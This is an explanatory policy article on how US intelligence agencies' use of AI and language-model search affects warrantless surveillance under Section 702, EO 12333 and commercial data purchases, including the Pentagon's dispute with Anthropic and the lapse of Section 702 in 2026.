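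At least one of the documents Rather asked for may now be available in some form. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's web page for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still lists the report as classified, but also offers a copy in the office's FOIA reading room, which holds released records. If the ACLU was right in April 2024 that no version was public, the office must have posted the copy later. The page gives no release date and doesn't mention the lawsuit, so it doesn't show whether the ACLU's suit led to the release.

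### What the inspectors found

Before the ACLU sued, the NSA Office of the Inspector General had published its main findings only as a short summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). The inspectors found that the NSA had taken steps to build AI into its intelligence work but needed to improve how it kept an inventory of its AI capabilities and how it set and communicated the rules for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

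In the complaint, the ACLU's lawyers described these findings as "basic gaps" in how the NSA tracks its AI. That is harsher than the summary's phrase, "areas of improvement," and the summary doesn't include the number of tools that were missing or poorly documented. But the problem matters more than the summary's mild language suggests, because the 2024 framework relied on agencies to identify their own high-impact tools and apply safeguards to them, and an agency can't do this for a tool it has lost track of.

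A later audit suggests that the work was unfinished. Congress had ordered the audit in a 2022 law to find out how well the NSA was adopting AI, whether it was following the law's AI provisions, and what barriers were slowing adoption. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) describes the agency's system for governing AI as "still evolving" and says the NSA could strengthen its oversight of AI. The NSA agreed to the audit's recommendations, but the report's summary of the audit doesn't list them or say whether the agency had fixed its inventory.

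These audits partly answer the charge that nobody checks the government's AI. Inspectors with security clearances examined the NSA's work, found weaknesses and reported them to Congress, and both semiannual reports say the agency cooperated fully. But neither summary names an AI tool, gives an error rate, describes a safeguard for Americans' messages or says whether the NSA uses AI to search them.

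## How AI changes surveillance without a warrant

Intelligence agencies probably already use AI to search the messages they collect under Section 702. In 2023 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved new NSA rules on automated processing, and in 2024 it approved a CIA system that processes messages as they arrive. The government blacked out the technical details. But *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that these tools probably work like a search engine with a large language model built in. (Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

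An ordinary search engine looks for the words a user types. A language model can turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same with the user's question, and pick out the documents whose numbers are most similar. It can find a message that shares no words with the question. This matters because officials had typed names, email addresses and phone numbers in mind when they wrote the strictest rules on searching for Americans.

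### One American, two searches

Under Section 702, the court approves the government's procedures each year, but the NSA chooses the targets. It had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an essay by a Brennan Center analyst. That is almost three times as many as in 2017.

A hypothetical American student, Nora, emails a foreign official abroad. The NSA has targeted him, so it collects her messages to him too. She tells him that forty people with banners will be outside his country's consulate in Chicago on Friday. The FBI is investigating whether his government secretly organises demonstrations in the United States.

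If an FBI agent typed Nora's email address into the database, that would be a US-person query, because the address is likely to identify a particular American. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the safeguards. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and avoid pulling in unrelated material. Under a 2024 law, a supervisor or FBI attorney must approve the search in advance, except in emergencies. The system records the search term, and the FBI and the Justice Department check it afterwards. The agent could find the email only if the official was among the roughly 3% of targets whose raw messages the FBI receives.

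Now suppose the agent asks a language model which of the official's contacts are helping to organise protests. Although Nora never used the word "protest" and nobody gave the model her name, it finds her email and names her in its summary.

Just Security's essay warns that a model can get around the limits on searching for particular Americans by searching everyone's messages. That is partly right, but an agent's question to the model would still have to follow some rules. All four agencies with access to the data define a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve it, which presumably includes a question put to a model. The court took a similar approach to the NSA's 2023 rules, letting the agency treat automated sorting and labelling as "processing" rather than querying only if the software neither showed the information to a person nor acted on it. The *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed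 Queries* note concludes that a human still has to start and justify each search.

The agent's question probably isn't a US-person query, because the word "protests" doesn't identify a particular American. If it isn't, the extra protections for Americans don't apply. The agent might not need advance approval, and the FBI wouldn't include Nora in its count of searches for Americans. Those safeguards would apply if the agent then searched for her name, but the agent would already have read about her. An agent could always have searched for "protest" and read the results, but a model makes this practical for far more messages and can find people whom a keyword search would miss.

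### Does the FBI need a warrant?

An agent doesn't have to ask a judge even to search for Nora's address. But in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial court in New York held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for such a search. Gorski posted about the ruling in January 2025, although the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) dates it to February.

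Officers arrested the defendant, a lawful permanent resident, at an airport in 2011 while he was on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, held that the government could collect, without a warrant, his emails with foreign targets. But it said that searching the stored emails for information about him was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back to the trial court.

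The trial court reasoned that without a warrant requirement, the government could stockpile Americans' messages and search them "on demand without limitation". The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence. The court agreed that the searches served national security, but found that the government hadn't explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. The searches had taken place over many months, with no emergency. The court still refused to suppress the evidence, because agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. The defendant's second appeal was pending in March 2026.

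The surveillance court reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, holding that the rules on targeting, searching and handling Americans' information made these searches reasonable without a warrant. The Texas note favors this view, arguing that a phone can contain a record of someone's whole life, while the Section 702 database contains only a small part of it. This argument is good in Nora's case, since the database has one of her emails, but weaker for a journalist who regularly writes to people the NSA has targeted.

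Courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for these searches. A defender of the programme, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares calling them "warrantless" to calling a microwave "unlicensed", since no law requires a licence for one. The comparison holds only if the Constitution doesn't require a warrant.

The *Hasbajrami* ruling concerned searches that used an American's identifier, so it might not help Nora if a model found her. A new law that required a warrant only for searches of typed names would not cover the model's search. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) proposes requiring a court order before agents access an American's messages, which could cover both kinds of search.

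### The searches nobody counted

A dispute over a much simpler tool shows how the FBI can lose track of searches. From 2014, its main system for this data let agents narrow their search results by choosing a person from a list of participants. The FBI treated this as filtering, so agents didn't have to justify it or get approval, and the system didn't record it. The Justice Department noticed the problem in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that each use of the filter was a new query. The FBI switched it off, then restored it with the usual safeguards.

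The oversight board's staff thought the privacy risk had been small because the filter almost always showed messages that the original search had already found, so agents saw little extra material. But an agent could search for a foreigner and then use the filter to pick out an American, which is the step the stricter rules are supposed to control.

In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to other filtering tools. Its opinion is secret, but according to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a similar tool and the NSA and CIA also had them. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules on searching for Americans.

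Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* dates the opinion to 17 March and quotes the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who expected the government to release it within 15 days. The government missed that deadline, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the opinion was still unpublished in early December. There is no public evidence that the filters use AI, but the same question arises when an agent asks a chatbot a follow-up question about its results: whether the follow-up is a new search.

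The missing searches make the FBI's published counts hard to interpret:

| Reporting year | Americans' search terms used by the FBI |
|---|---:|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The last two figures are yearly totals, though Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* describes them as if they were for December 2024 and November 2025. The 2025 figure covers 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. The FBI counts each distinct search term once, however often agents use it.

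Much of the fall in searches since 2022 is probably real. Congress tightened the rules, and Justice Department officials worry that agents now avoid even justified searches because of the paperwork and fear of discipline. But the 2024 total leaves out searches made with the filter. If the press reports are right, the 2025 total is incomplete too.

The same problem affects the best evidence that the FBI follows the rules. Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of its searches for Americans complied between April 2024 and April 2025, but they could check only the searches the FBI had identified, and the unrecorded filter was available for most of that period. In a report, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board still concluded that the 2024 reforms were helping. The Board never voted on the report because it lacked a quorum. The report also shows that searches involving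 political, religious or media figures and organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, which the FBI attributed to operational needs and better familiarity with the rules.

### Collection no court approves

If the NSA had collected Nora's email under Executive Order 12333, she would have less protection. No court approves this collection or the rules for searching it, and the agencies can collect in bulk without a target. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. The recordings could have included an American tourist's call home from Nassau.

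According to the Just Security essay, this collection is almost certainly much larger than Section 702's, but the government publishes no comparable figures. The executive branch writes and enforces its own rules. To search this data for an American, the FBI needs only a "valid purpose" and must comply with the law. No specific rules like those for Section 702 searches apply, so even without AI, an agent could search for Nora by name with fewer safeguards.

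Language models could weaken two other protections. Agencies generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft those findings for huge numbers of messages, leaving the official to approve them with little scrutiny. Agencies also usually replace Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1". Someone who wants the name has to ask for it, which leaves a record. But a model given several reports about a student organising a protest in Chicago might identify USP1 as Nora without anyone requesting the name.

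These are predictions about what models could do, and no public evidence shows that agencies have used them this way. Automation could also protect privacy. The surveillance court accepted this possibility when it approved the NSA's processing rules, noting that one NSA system produced smaller datasets that were less likely to contain Americans' information. The agencies could program a model to hide names and log every question, but outsiders can't tell whether they have done so.

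### Records the government buys

Agencies can also buy Americans' location records, browsing histories and other personal data from brokers without going to court. In *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter*, its ruling on phone location records, to records covering shorter periods. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the government says it needs a warrant when it forces a company to hand over such records, but not when it buys them.

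Agencies seem to buy data in large quantities. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day. A 2024 policy calls for extra protection of sensitive commercial data, but lets each agency decide which datasets are sensitive and which safeguards to use.

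Intelligence agencies could combine such records before language models existed. Older software usually linked them through something they shared, such as a name or phone number. A model can also compare what people write and how they write it. Researchers have used models to match anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and to infer people's politics from text that didn't state them. If Nora posted about the protest under a false name, a model might connect the post to her, and bought location data might show her phone outside the consulate on Friday. An analyst could also start without a suspect and ask who in the data was likely to attend a protest.

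Better testing may not fix the mistakes models make when they predict behaviour. Suppose a model flags Nora as a future threat and she never does anything violent. Officials couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or something had changed her mind. Meanwhile, she might face extra questioning at the border.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this kind of surveillance. The military had put Anthropic's language model, Claude, on its classified systems under a contract that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which purports to stop anyone from using its tools in Defense Department work. Anthropic sued. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight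 other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI.

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon punished it for speech that the First Amendment protects. The two groups argue that this speech, Anthropic's advocacy for strict limits on government AI, is critical to protecting the public. They say AI can search huge collections of personal data in ways that invade privacy, discourage people from speaking freely and make discriminatory profiling easier. They also say existing privacy laws don't prevent this, because the government has long exploited loopholes in them. The ACLU's announcement quotes Toomey, not Gorski, who makes her own argument about the dispute in a Guardian article they wrote together.

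The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that the law and Pentagon policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans, so no extra restriction was needed. But the Pentagon doesn't count buying Americans' data in bulk as mass domestic surveillance. A company could therefore allow "any lawful use", believe it had ruled out mass surveillance, and still see the military use its model to profile millions of people from purchased records. That doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to do this, and the brief's argument about speech doesn't require proof that it does.

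The strongest reason to doubt the more alarming predictions is that Section 702 doesn't allow comprehensive monitoring of any American. For that reason, the oversight board unanimously called the programme a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" in 2014. AI doesn't change which messages the NSA may collect under that law. But this argument doesn't apply to commercial data, which can show where someone goes and what they read every day.

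The ACLU and CDT want Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate didn't take it up. The Act would close an important gap, particularly for location data after *Chatrie*, but it would not require a warrant to search messages the NSA had already collected. The Brennan Center analyst also wants Congress to make agencies show that their rules on keeping data, hiding names and searching for Americans still work when the agencies use language models.

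### Section 702 after its expiry

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026 after passing short extensions in the spring. Democratic support had collapsed when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Lawmakers also disagreed over reforms, including a warrant requirement. An amendment to require warrants had failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 vote.

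Collection continues despite the repeal of Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court's existing orders remain in force until they expire. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

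After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Getting orders for hundreds of thousands of people would be hard, and many probably wouldn't qualify. In June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If that led to more surveillance without court-approved rules, expiry could leave some Americans with less protection.

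Intelligence officials have a good case that the programme is valuable. Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59% in 2024. But that figure doesn't measure how much agents need to search for Americans without a warrant. Only 28% of the FBI's searches for Americans returned any Section 702 information in 2025. The oversight board's staff reported that such searches had helped stop threats to life and infrastructure. Officials also say they often run these searches before they have enough evidence for a warrant. Emergency exceptions to a warrant requirement would help with urgent threats, but not with early leads that aren't yet urgent.

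In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, want to renew it before their party takes control of Congress in January. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hope to renew it through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November and asked for a warrant requirement and limits on buying data. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.
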